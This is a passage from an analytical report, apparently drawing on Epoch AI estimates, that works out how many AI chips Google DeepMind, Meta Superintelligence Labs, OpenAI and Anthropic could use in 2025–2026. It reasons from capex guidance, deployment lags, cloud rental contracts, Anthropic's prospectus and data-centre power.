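| Microsoft | About $175 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion |
| Total | $720–745 billion |

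Oracle is left out because its guidance follows a fiscal year that ends in May. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* calculated that the other four spent over $416 billion in 2025, so their guidance implies growth of 73 to 79%. The comparison is rough because the 2025 total includes Amazon's finance leases, while *Over $700 Billion for 2026* reports that Amazon's guidance covers only cash. Including finance leases, Amazon spent $54.77 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 65% more than a year earlier, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

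Microsoft's figure is the hardest to interpret. Its guidance fell from $190 billion to $175 billion during the year, but Platformonomics lists it as "still" $190 billion, which suggests that Microsoft changed what the figure covers rather than what it plans to buy. According to Siliconcent's *The AI Infrastructure Market Map*, Microsoft also attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion to higher component prices, which raise spending without adding chips.

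Epoch AI expects growth of about 70% in industry-wide AI spending to increase computing capacity two- to threefold, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending rises by 75% and each dollar buys 30% more computing power, the chips bought that year add 2.3 times as much as those bought the year before. Worldwide sales exceeded 10 million H100e in 2025, so they would exceed 23 million in 2026. Nvidia's revenue implies 12 to 13 million H100e of Blackwell GPUs for the year to late October, which fits within that total and leaves room for Rubin, TPUs and other chips. But higher prices would lower the total, and shifting $10 billion from B300s to TPUs would raise it by 1.3 million H100e without changing capex.

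Capex guidance is less informative about any one company, but it can help test whether the 2025 shares of Nvidia's sales still hold. Nvidia's results for three quarters and its forecast for the fourth point to about $390 billion of data-centre revenue in the fiscal year to January 2027. Meta's 13% share would be $51 billion, or 35 to 39% of its capex, close to the 35% in 2025. Microsoft's 21% share would be $82 billion, or 43 to 47% of its capex, up from 37% the year before. Either Microsoft is spending a much larger part of its capex on Nvidia products, or its share of Nvidia's sales has fallen. Using the 21% for 2026 may therefore overestimate Microsoft's chips.

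## From chips a company owns to chips its AI lab can use

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Meta about 2.3 million, but their AI labs could use far less. Some of the chips were not running yet, and many of the others served cloud customers, advertising and other products. After subtracting these chips, Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind could use about 32% of Google's chips and Meta Superintelligence Labs about 39% of Meta's.

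### How long chips take to start running

The deployment lag has two main parts, server assembly and installation in a data centre. Nvidia often books a sale before either has begun. Epoch AI has found little detailed evidence of how long these steps take.

The most useful figures come from CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Both periods start when CoreWeave receives the hardware, so they exclude any time the chips spent with a server maker.

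Google has given no comparable figure. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in March 2026 that the company tries to have chips and data centres ready at the same time, so that chips don't sit in a warehouse for months. She also said that construction can run late (Alphabet transcript, 2026).

Faults in a new product can delay the whole industry. In early 2025, Nvidia's GB200 racks had heating problems, and cloud companies reportedly waited months to use many of the racks they had received. Sales figures for the first half of 2025 therefore overstate the number of working chips more than usual. Epoch knows of no comparable problem with the later GB300 racks. Epoch also argues that a lasting bottleneck would eventually reduce sales, because customers have little reason to keep buying chips they can't install. Strong sales are therefore some evidence that customers installed the chips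 they bought earlier.

Epoch assumes a lag between sale and operation of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one. With a one-quarter lag, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September, which gives Epoch's figure of 16 million H100e running out of 20 million sold. With a two-quarter lag, the cutoff is the end of June, which gives 12 million.

Each quarter of delay removes a fifth of the total because the industry was selling about 4 million H100e a quarter. At 1 million a quarter, the same delay would have removed 5%.

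Applying the same lag to every chip can also give the wrong answer. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100e to 20 million. If every chip waited a year, only the first 6.7 million would be running at the end of 2025. Epoch imagines an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start immediately. A third of the 13.3 million sold during 2025 would then be running too, for a total of 11.1 million.

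Amazon's Trainium chips may need no adjustment, because those that Amazon said had "landed" may already have been working.

### The estimate for Google DeepMind

Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owns, subtracts those not yet running, and divides the rest between Google Cloud and everything else. It then estimates DeepMind's share of each part. Only one of the inputs comes from a company statement.

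| Quantity | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95–1.58 million | Estimate from Nvidia's revenue |
| TPUs owned | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07–4.55 million | Estimate from Broadcom's revenue |
| Share of owned chips running | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed deployment lag |
| Google Cloud's share | 50% | 45–55% | Company statement |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Guess, with some indirect evidence |
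| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Guess, with some indirect evidence |
| Chips DeepMind can use | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | Result |

The medians give nearly the same result by hand:

- Google owned 4.98 million H100e. With 69% running, that leaves about 3.42 million.
- Half of these, 1.71 million, served Google Cloud. DeepMind's 35% is 0.60 million.
- The other 1.71 million served the rest of Google. DeepMind's 57% is 0.97 million.
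- The two parts add up to 1.57 million, compared with Epoch's simulated median of 1.58 million.

The company statement has little effect on the result. Raising Cloud's assumed share from 45% to 55% lowers the estimate for DeepMind from 1.61 million H100e to 1.54 million. Raising either of DeepMind's two guessed shares from the bottom of its range to the top adds about 0.7 million. Epoch also assumes that if one guess is too high, the other probably is too, which widens the final range.

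The assumed lag also affects whether DeepMind or OpenAI is estimated to have more computing power. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that Google had around 4 million H100e running, assuming a lag of exactly one quarter. DeepMind's 46% of that fleet would be 1.84 million, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.74 million. If Google's fleet is instead the later figure of 3.42 million, DeepMind would have slightly less than OpenAI.

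### What supports the two guesses

Epoch counts part of the Cloud half as DeepMind's because those chips run the Gemini models that businesses access through Google Cloud, even though DeepMind can't necessarily use them for research. The rest of the Cloud half runs other companies' models or goes to customers who rent chips directly.

Epoch sets a rough upper limit on business use of Gemini by comparing Google with its rivals. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first in AI sales to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third. Epoch agrees with the order but doesn't fully trust the firm's market share figures. Anthropic probably used fewer than 1 million H100e to run its models for all its customers, so Google probably needed fewer than that for its business customers. The Cloud half had 1.6 to 2 million H100e, which makes a DeepMind share above 50% unlikely.

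The main evidence for the other half is an expense that Alphabet calls "Alphabet-level activities". It totaled $16.8 billion in 2025, mostly for shared AI research and development but also for legal costs and philanthropy. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year and used close to 900,000 H100e for it.

DeepMind mainly uses TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so its computing probably costs less than OpenAI's. Epoch estimates that it costs less than $1 per H100e-hour, or less than $8,760 per H100e for a full year. If half of the $16.8 billion went on computing, it would pay for at least 960,000 H100e. The 50% share is only an illustration, and Epoch thinks a figure above 1 million H100e may be too high.

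Even 960,000 would take up nearly all of DeepMind's 970,000 H100e in the non-Cloud half, leaving almost nothing for the Gemini app or the AI summaries in Google Search, which Epoch also counts as DeepMind's. This suggests that DeepMind's share is above 57%. But Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and also needs many chips, and Google uses AI for translation, maps and self-driving cars.

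### SemiAnalysis's 40% and Google's half

SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's total computing capacity went to DeepMind training, which Epoch AI interprets as including research. This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement that about half went to Google Cloud. Training is not part of Cloud, so the two figures together would leave only about 10% of capacity for everything else.

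On Epoch's estimate of the running fleet, DeepMind training would have used 1.37 million H100e, leaving only 0.34 million for search, advertising, YouTube, self-driving cars and consumer versions of Gemini. By comparison, Epoch's estimates imply that Meta used about 0.83 million H100e outside its AI lab, mostly to recommend posts and advertisements. Google could hardly have run a similar advertising business and all its other services on less than half as many.

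The two figures may not measure the same thing. Ashkenazi spoke of machine learning ("ML") compute, and Epoch doesn't know whether she was dividing up electrical power, money or computing speed. Her figure for 2025 is also less firm than it appears, because Epoch takes it from a press article that says Google "expected" to allocate about half of its capacity to Cloud.

Her statements about 2026 are better documented. In February she said "just over half" would go to Cloud that year, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. In March she said "approximately half or just over half". These are also forecasts, and they don't show what Google did in 2025.

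If the 40% and one-half figures are both right, DeepMind had well over Epoch's median of 1.58 million H100e. Training would account for 40% of the running fleet, and DeepMind's assumed share of Cloud for another 17.5%. Together that is 1.97 million H100e before counting consumer use of Gemini, a total still within Epoch's 90% interval.

### Google's split in 2026

Ashkenazi said in July 2026 that Google was still short of computing capacity, with strong demand from cloud customers and inside the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google's own researchers have had to queue for TPUs because the company sold so much capacity to outsiders, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting.

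SemiAnalysis's more recent articles also suggest that DeepMind is losing ground. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google Cloud has won the contest with DeepMind for chips. They expect more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 to go directly to Anthropic, in addition to the TPUs Anthropic rents from Google. However, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) expect in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that Anthropic will overtake DeepMind as a user of TPUs only by 2029, which would mean DeepMind is still the larger user.

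DeepMind could lose chips even if Cloud's share stayed at half. If outside customers took more of the Cloud half, cutting DeepMind's share of it from 35% to 20%, DeepMind's share of the whole fleet would fall from 46% to about 39%. Google can also change the split during the year. Ashkenazi said in March that the company moves TPUs to wherever it needs them, so an annual figure may not match the split on 31 December.

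Estimates for 2026 also have to account for TPUs that Google sells. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue included TPU sales, and Alphabet spent money on inventory for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. TPUs that Google holds for sale aren't available to DeepMind, even if an estimator counts them as Google's.

These sales were small at first. Kan and colleagues estimate that they totaled about $1.2 billion in the second quarter, at about $35 billion per gigawatt. That comes to 34 megawatts, or about 20,000 TPUv7s at 1,700 watts each. But they estimate that undelivered orders exceed $150 billion, so the deduction could become large.

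### The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs

Epoch AI uses the same method for Meta, although Meta has given no figure for how it divides its chips. The steps are:

- Meta owned 2.31 million H100e.
- About 74% were running, or 1.72 million.
- Meta Superintelligence Labs used an assumed 52% of those, or 892,000.
- Adding a small allowance for rented chips gives a median of 996,000, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

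Meta's running share is higher than Google's 69% because its fleet grew more slowly. In 2025 Meta's owned chips increased 2.8-fold and Google's 3.7-fold, so a smaller proportion of Meta's chips were recent purchases still waiting to be installed.

The 52% is the weakest input. Epoch gives it a 90% interval of 33 to 81% and calls the assumption "vibe-sy". The lab shares Meta's chips with the company's recommendation systems. Those systems help bring in more than $200 billion a year in advertising revenue, so Meta has good reason to give them a large share.

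Meta said that most of its 2025 capex would go to its "core business", but this leaves a wide range for its AI lab's share of AI spending. If 70% of capex went to AI and the core business received 51% of the total, including the 30% unrelated to AI, recommendation systems would receive 21% of capex. That is 30% of AI spending, so the lab could have received the other 70%. If the core business received 70% of capex instead, recommendation systems would receive 40% of capex, and the lab's share of AI spending would fall to 43%.

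Outside estimates are closer to an even split. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 said that 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs served recommendation systems. SemiAnalysis attributed roughly half of the computing capacity Meta added in 2025 to the lab, but that figure doesn't cover the capacity Meta already had.

The lab's share of Meta's fleet depends on how much computing capacity it already had, as well as its share of new chips. Epoch estimates that Meta had 562,000 H100e running at the end of 2024, of which 248,000 served advanced AI work. The running fleet then grew by about 1.16 million H100e. Adding half of that growth to the original 248,000 would give the lab about 828,000, or 48% of the fleet. But SemiAnalysis attributed surprisingly little of Meta's 2024 capacity to the lab. If the lab started 2025 with almost nothing, half of the growth would give it only 34% of the fleet, near the bottom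 of Epoch's range.

The evidence for 2024 is firmer. Late that year, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train advanced models on it. The cluster was about 15% of Meta's AI computing capacity, so the lab's share was probably at least 15%. Epoch can't rule out that other teams used some of the cluster, since the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s.

The lab's share may have risen since Meta's remark about capex and the podcast estimates. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" but gave no number. Epoch still had no hard figures from Meta on the split when it published its estimate in September 2026. Rentals to outsiders may now make the split even harder to estimate. Kan and colleagues describe Meta as selling spare capacity on terms that let it take the chips back for its researchers.

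Uncertainty about the share of a company's chips that its lab can use matters less for comparing Meta's lab with OpenAI than for comparing DeepMind with OpenAI. To match Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, Meta Superintelligence Labs would have needed about all of Meta's running chips. DeepMind would have needed 51% of Google's, and Epoch assumes it had 46%.

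## Cloud rental contracts and spending on compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so estimators can't divide up a parent company's fleet as they do for DeepMind and Meta. They can start from the rental bill instead. Epoch AI converts a bill into chips as follows:

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

An H100e-hour is one hour's use of computing power equal to one H100's, and a year has 8,760 hours. The result includes idle chips because the customer usually pays for them too.

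### Anthropic at the end of 2024

The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Spending was growing quickly, so the annual rate on 31 December 2024 was between these two totals. A smooth growth curve through both gives $4 billion a year. Epoch assumes that spending grew somewhat faster during 2025 than this curve implies, which lowers the estimate to $3.58 billion.

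For the price, Epoch uses $1.95 per H100e-hour. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, since it signed for several years and also used cheaper TPUs and Trainiums. The calculation is then:

- $1.95 × 8,760 = $17,082 per H100e per year
- $3.58 billion ÷ $17,082 = about 209,600 H100e

Epoch's simulated median is 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The same spending would pay for 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour and 163,000 at $2.50. An easy mistake is to divide the full-year total of $2.5 billion by the price, which would give only 146,000.

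Anthropic has since published figures that allow a check on the spending rate, in the public prospectus (S-1) it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. The company spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. That was four times as much as a year earlier, judging by the growth rate in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

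Anthropic therefore spent about $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $0.93 billion in the first. The first-quarter figure is equivalent to $3.7 billion a year, but spending grew by half between the two quarters, so the annual rate at the start of January was probably closer to $3 billion. At $1.95 an hour for each H100e, that would pay for about 176,000 H100e, which is 16% below Epoch's median but well within its interval.

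### Bills for 2025 and 2026

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch estimates from these totals that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The median is close to the 1.74 million that Epoch calculates from OpenAI's electrical capacity. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at each year-end, while the spending method has to infer a year-end rate from the whole year's spending.

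Anthropic spent only 42% as much on computing as OpenAI in 2025, yet it had about three-quarters as much electrical capacity, according to OpenAI's memo to investors. Epoch suggested that Anthropic might have added capacity late in the year or might have cheaper chips. The prospectus supports both explanations. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Subtracting first-half spending leaves $5.0 billion for the second half, an annual rate of $9.9 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, the annual rate was about $13.4 billion.

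Anthropic's spending rate at the end of 2025 was therefore probably between those two figures. If it had 1.19 million H100e, as Epoch estimates from power, it was paying between $0.95 and $1.29 per H100e-hour. That is slightly below the market price for Nvidia chips at the time, as expected for a fleet with so many Trainiums and TPUs.

For 2026, the price Anthropic pays for compute is now a larger uncertainty than the total it spends. The $5.6 billion it spent in the second quarter would pay for an average of 2.2 million H100e at $1.15 an hour each, but only 1.3 million at $2. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so it will now have to publish accounts every quarter. Those accounts will improve the estimates only to the extent that outsiders can also estimate the price it pays.

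The method is weaker when a company's accounts combine cloud rental with other costs. SpaceX reports "infrastructure and cloud computing" as one item, and its AI spending on that item rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. Epoch guesses that $1 to $2 billion a year went on rented chips, enough to rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. Any error in this guess has little effect on the estimate of SpaceXAI's total, since most of its chips are in SpaceX's own data centres.

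### What an H100e-hour costs

In August 2025, SemiAnalysis surveyed rental prices for several Nvidia chips. Dividing each hourly price by the chip's speed in H100e makes the prices comparable. The prices below are per GPU, for contracts of about three years.

| Chip | Price per hour | H100e per GPU | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.30 | 1 | $1.30 |
| H200 | $1.60 | 1 | $1.60 |
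| GB200 | $3.30 | 2.5 | $1.30 |
| GB300 | $3.96 | 2.5 | $1.57 |

A GB200 costs two and a half times as much to rent as an H100 and does two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing a bill for GB200s by their rental price of $3.30 and treating the result as H100 equivalents would undercount the computing power by 60%.

Some customers paid far more in 2026. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October. Epoch presumes that these are Blackwells, equal to about 280,000 H100e, which gives the following price:

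- $920 million × 12 = $11.04 billion a year
- 280,000 × 8,760 = 2.45 billion H100e-hours a year
- $11.04 billion ÷ 2.45 billion = $4.50 per H100e-hour

At $1.45, the middle of the 2025 range, the same money would rent 870,000 H100e. An estimator who knew only the payment and used the older price would overestimate Google's chip count by a factor of three.

Rising market prices explain only part of the difference. According to Epoch, GPU-hour prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, which would raise $1.45 to about $1.90. The rest may be a premium for immediately available capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 because demand exceeded the capacity it had booked, and said this cost much more than its long contracts.

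Anthropic's deal with SpaceX also looks expensive. Under the original terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2. If it received only the 280,000 H100e in Colossus 1, it would pay $6.10 an hour for each H100e. At Google's price of $4.50, the same money would rent 380,000 H100e, so 100,000 of them would have to be in Colossus 2.

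Anthropic later expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That would rent about 940,000 H100e at $4.50 an hour each, or 2.9 million at the older price of $1.45. Epoch expects SpaceX's two Colossus sites to hold only roughly 2.1 million in early 2027, so the older price can't be right for this contract unless SpaceX supplies many of the chips from elsewhere.

But $4.50 an hour is just as misleading when applied to a whole fleet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At $4.50 an hour, that would pay for an average of 1.3 million H100e over the year, fewer than OpenAI already had at the end of 2025. At $1.45 to $1.90, it would pay for 3 to 3.9 million. Most of OpenAI's chips are on long contracts signed before prices rose, so the lower prices are a better guide to the average price it pays.

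### What Anthropic has signed

News reports usually give the total value of a cloud contract, which is much larger than a year's payments. In the version of its prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Treating that sum as one year's rent at $1.45 an hour per H100e would suggest that Anthropic had 71 million H100e, when the whole world had bought only about 20 million by the end of 2025.

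The main contracts below come from the prospectus and its first amendment of 2 November, as reported by Tom's Hardware, Hindustan Times and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Provider | Chips | Amount | Term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Five years per lease | Some capacity running in 2026, more from 2027; neither side can cancel except on default |
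| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Full capacity expected in December 2026; either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainiums and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same minimum-payment terms as Google |
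| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Same minimum-payment terms, but Anthropic can cancel undelivered parts |
| Nscale | Nvidia Rubin GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Anthropic pays only as Nscale delivers |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time |
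| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | No fixed dollar commitment |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on available capacity and other conditions |

The AMD deal and the TPUs in the last row are not part of the $900.9 billion.

### Why these totals don't measure present fleets

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion (less than 8%) is due in the year to September 2027. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, based on the slightly smaller figures in the first amendment, and the rest is due by 2045. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the providers had delivered everything. Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, an annual rate of $17.9 billion.

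Many of the contracted chips don't exist yet. Nscale, a British cloud company, has agreed to supply Anthropic from a site in West Virginia with about 460 megawatts of capacity. It expects to start in late 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*, so the contract adds nothing to Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2026. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that, as of 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

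Even the firmest commitments guarantee only eventual payment. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the chips, but it pays as they deliver capacity, as Sean (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Outsiders can infer from the minimum that Anthropic will probably rent a great many chips by the early 2030s, but they can infer very little about how many it has now.

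Other contracts may never reach their full value. About $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and permits. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that either side can give notice in January 2027 under one of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX and in March under the other, so both could be over by the end of May. Anthropic would then have paid for at most five months at the full rate after December, or $15.5 billion. Its fleet could also shrink suddenly, which an estimate that spread the $120.5 billion evenly to 2029 would miss.

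Adding up announcements also counts some contracts more than once. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the SpaceX arrangement as nearly $45 billion in May 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported it as up to $84.5 billion in September. By November it was $120.5 billion. The Google minimum rose from $111.1 billion to $114.5 billion and then $121.3 billion. In both cases, the latest figure replaces the earlier ones.

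Counts of physical chips can overlap in the same way. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would get up to a million TPUs from Google, with more than a gigawatt running by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. The TPUs that Anthropic now gets through Broadcom may be part of that million or in addition to it. The debt used to finance some of the TPUs also appears in several companies' accounts. One financing company, which bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

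### OpenAI, Meta and Google as customers

OpenAI has not published a comparable list. It filed confidentially for its own stock market listing, which it has postponed until 2027. Besides its cloud contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, it signed contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. The largest figure associated with OpenAI, $500 billion for the Stargate project, covers infrastructure whose costs it expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Dividing that sum by a rental price would wrongly treat the cost of building data centres as rent.

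Nvidia wrote in its annual report that cloud purchases by "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue in the year to January 2026. Epoch thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself as "an AI research and deployment company". Companies often disclose a customer when it passes 10% of revenue, but Nvidia didn't say whether this one had.

Some of the other large contracts are known from company filings and press reports collected by Epoch:

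| Customer | Provider | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | $22 billion | Signed in 2025 |
| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2 billion to the end of 2031 | Starting up during 2026; the two signed another deal in April 2026 |
| Meta | Google | $10 billion over six years | Probably little or nothing running by the end of 2025 |
| Meta | Oracle | $20 billion, length unknown | Neither company has confirmed it |
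| Meta | Nebius | $3 billion over five years | Probably little or nothing running by the end of 2025 |
| Google | SpaceX | $920 million a month | Begins in October 2026 |
| Reflection AI | SpaceX | $150 million a month | Signed in 2026 |

Meta's four contracts would cost it $7 to $8 billion a year if the Oracle deal also lasts six years. That would eventually rent more than 600,000 H100e at Epoch's median price for Meta, $1.34 an hour per H100e. Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 is only 91,000. It assumes a one-in-four chance that none of the rented capacity was running by then, and that if some was, Meta was probably spending less than $3.5 billion a year on it. The evidence for such a low figure comes mainly from CoreWeave.

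### What CoreWeave's accounts reveal

CoreWeave discloses the share of its revenue that comes from each customer providing more than 10%, but doesn't name them. In the first quarter of 2026, one customer accounted for 45% of its roughly $2 billion in revenue and another for 20%, and no other customer reached 10%. The largest customer had also provided 72% of revenue in 2025, which is consistent with it being Microsoft, historically CoreWeave's dominant customer. Epoch considers it almost certain that the second was OpenAI.

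Meta must then have been below 10%:

- $2 billion × 4 = $8 billion of revenue a year
- 10% × $8 billion = $800 million a year

The full contract is worth about $2.3 billion a year, so Meta was paying for at most about a third of it. At $1.34 an hour, $800 million would rent 68,000 H100e. An estimate that assumed the contract was already running in full would have been nearly 200,000.

The result depends on who the second customer was. If it was Meta rather than OpenAI, Meta was paying about $1.6 billion a year, twice the supposed maximum. That would still be less than the full contract, and CoreWeave's chief executive had said the capacity would come online in 2026.

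CoreWeave's revenue also provides a rough check on rental prices. The company had bought about 850,000 H100e by the end of 2025. If all of them had been generating revenue in early 2026, revenue of $8 billion a year would mean an average of $1.07 per H100e-hour. Some were not yet installed, so the true average was probably higher. If only 60% were generating revenue, for example, it would be about $1.80.

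Smaller customers don't appear in these disclosures. CoreWeave issued a press release announcing a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors did not find the contract in any of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. The disclosures also don't show who ends up using the chips. If Microsoft rents GPUs from CoreWeave and lets OpenAI use them, CoreWeave's accounts show a sale to Microsoft.

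### Models that the clouds serve themselves

Businesses can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Developers earn money from this inference (running a finished model for users), but they may be unable to use the same chips for their own research.

Epoch counts these chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of its revenue from OpenAI's models, but stopped after a renegotiation in April 2026. In May, Epoch estimated that Microsoft's chips might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. Adding 25% to the end-2025 estimate of 1.74 million H100e would mean about 435,000 more.

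For Anthropic, Epoch estimates the amount of cloud-hosted inference from payments to the clouds:

- Anthropic paid its cloud partners a revenue share of $360 million in 2025.
- The partners reportedly get about half of the gross profit on these sales. If gross profit is 40 to 80% of sales, their share is 20 to 40% of sales.
- Sales through the clouds were therefore between $0.9 and $1.8 billion. Epoch settles on roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models.
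- Most of Anthropic's computing went on research and training, so cloud-hosted inference used only about 10% of the total.

Figures in the prospectus lead to a similar estimate. Serving all its customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025, and 20 to 25% of that is at most 9 to 11% of the spending. In the first half of 2026, serving took at most 27%, so a quarter of it would be at most about 7%. But sales through the clouds may have grown. OpenAI claimed that its own accounting rules would cut Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion. Epoch infers from this that OpenAI put the clouds' part of Anthropic's revenue at somewhat more than a quarter.

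The choice of rule changes the comparison between the two developers at the end of 2025:

| Cloud-hosted inference | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted for Anthropic only, as Epoch does | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million | 1.5 times |
| Excluded for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 1.6 times |
| Included for both | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 1.8 times |

Using the same rule for both developers gives OpenAI a larger lead than Epoch's published medians do. This adjustment assumes that the Anthropic estimate already includes chips used for cloud-hosted inference. That estimate is based on the electrical capacity in OpenAI's memo, and it's unclear whether OpenAI counted those chips. In May, Epoch assumed that OpenAI had not and that including them would add roughly 25%. On that assumption, Anthropic would have about 1.5 million H100e in the last row, and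 OpenAI's lead would be back to 1.5 times.

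## Electrical power and data-centre sites as evidence of chip numbers

The estimates of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025 are based on electrical power. Chipmakers publish how much power their chips draw but seldom what customers pay for them, so it can be easier to estimate chip numbers from megawatts than from dollars. Outsiders still have to work out which chips a company uses and what its megawatt figure includes.

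### From megawatts to chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its server also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans, so in Nvidia's standard eight-GPU server each H100 accounts for 1,275 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment, such as network switches. The result, about 1,450 watts, is the IT power per chip.

A building draws more than its IT power because it also has to cool the equipment. Engineers call the ratio of total power to IT power the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7. The number of chips is then:

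chips = building power ÷ PUE ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

If a company reports IT power, the estimator does not need to divide by PUE. A building that draws 100 megawatts in total at a PUE of 1.3 can power about 53,000 H100s. An estimator who mistook the 100 megawatts for IT power would get 69,000, and one who divided the 100 megawatts by the chip's own 700 watts would get 143,000.

| Chip | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
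|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1,275 watts | 1,453 watts | 690 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1,833 watts | 2,090 watts | 1,210 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 1,944 watts | 2,216 watts | 1,140 |
| Trainium2 | No official figure | 871 watts | 750 |

One gigawatt can power about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. Amazon has not published the server power of its Trainium2 chip, so Epoch estimated that figure from its own study of data centres.

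### CoreWeave's filings

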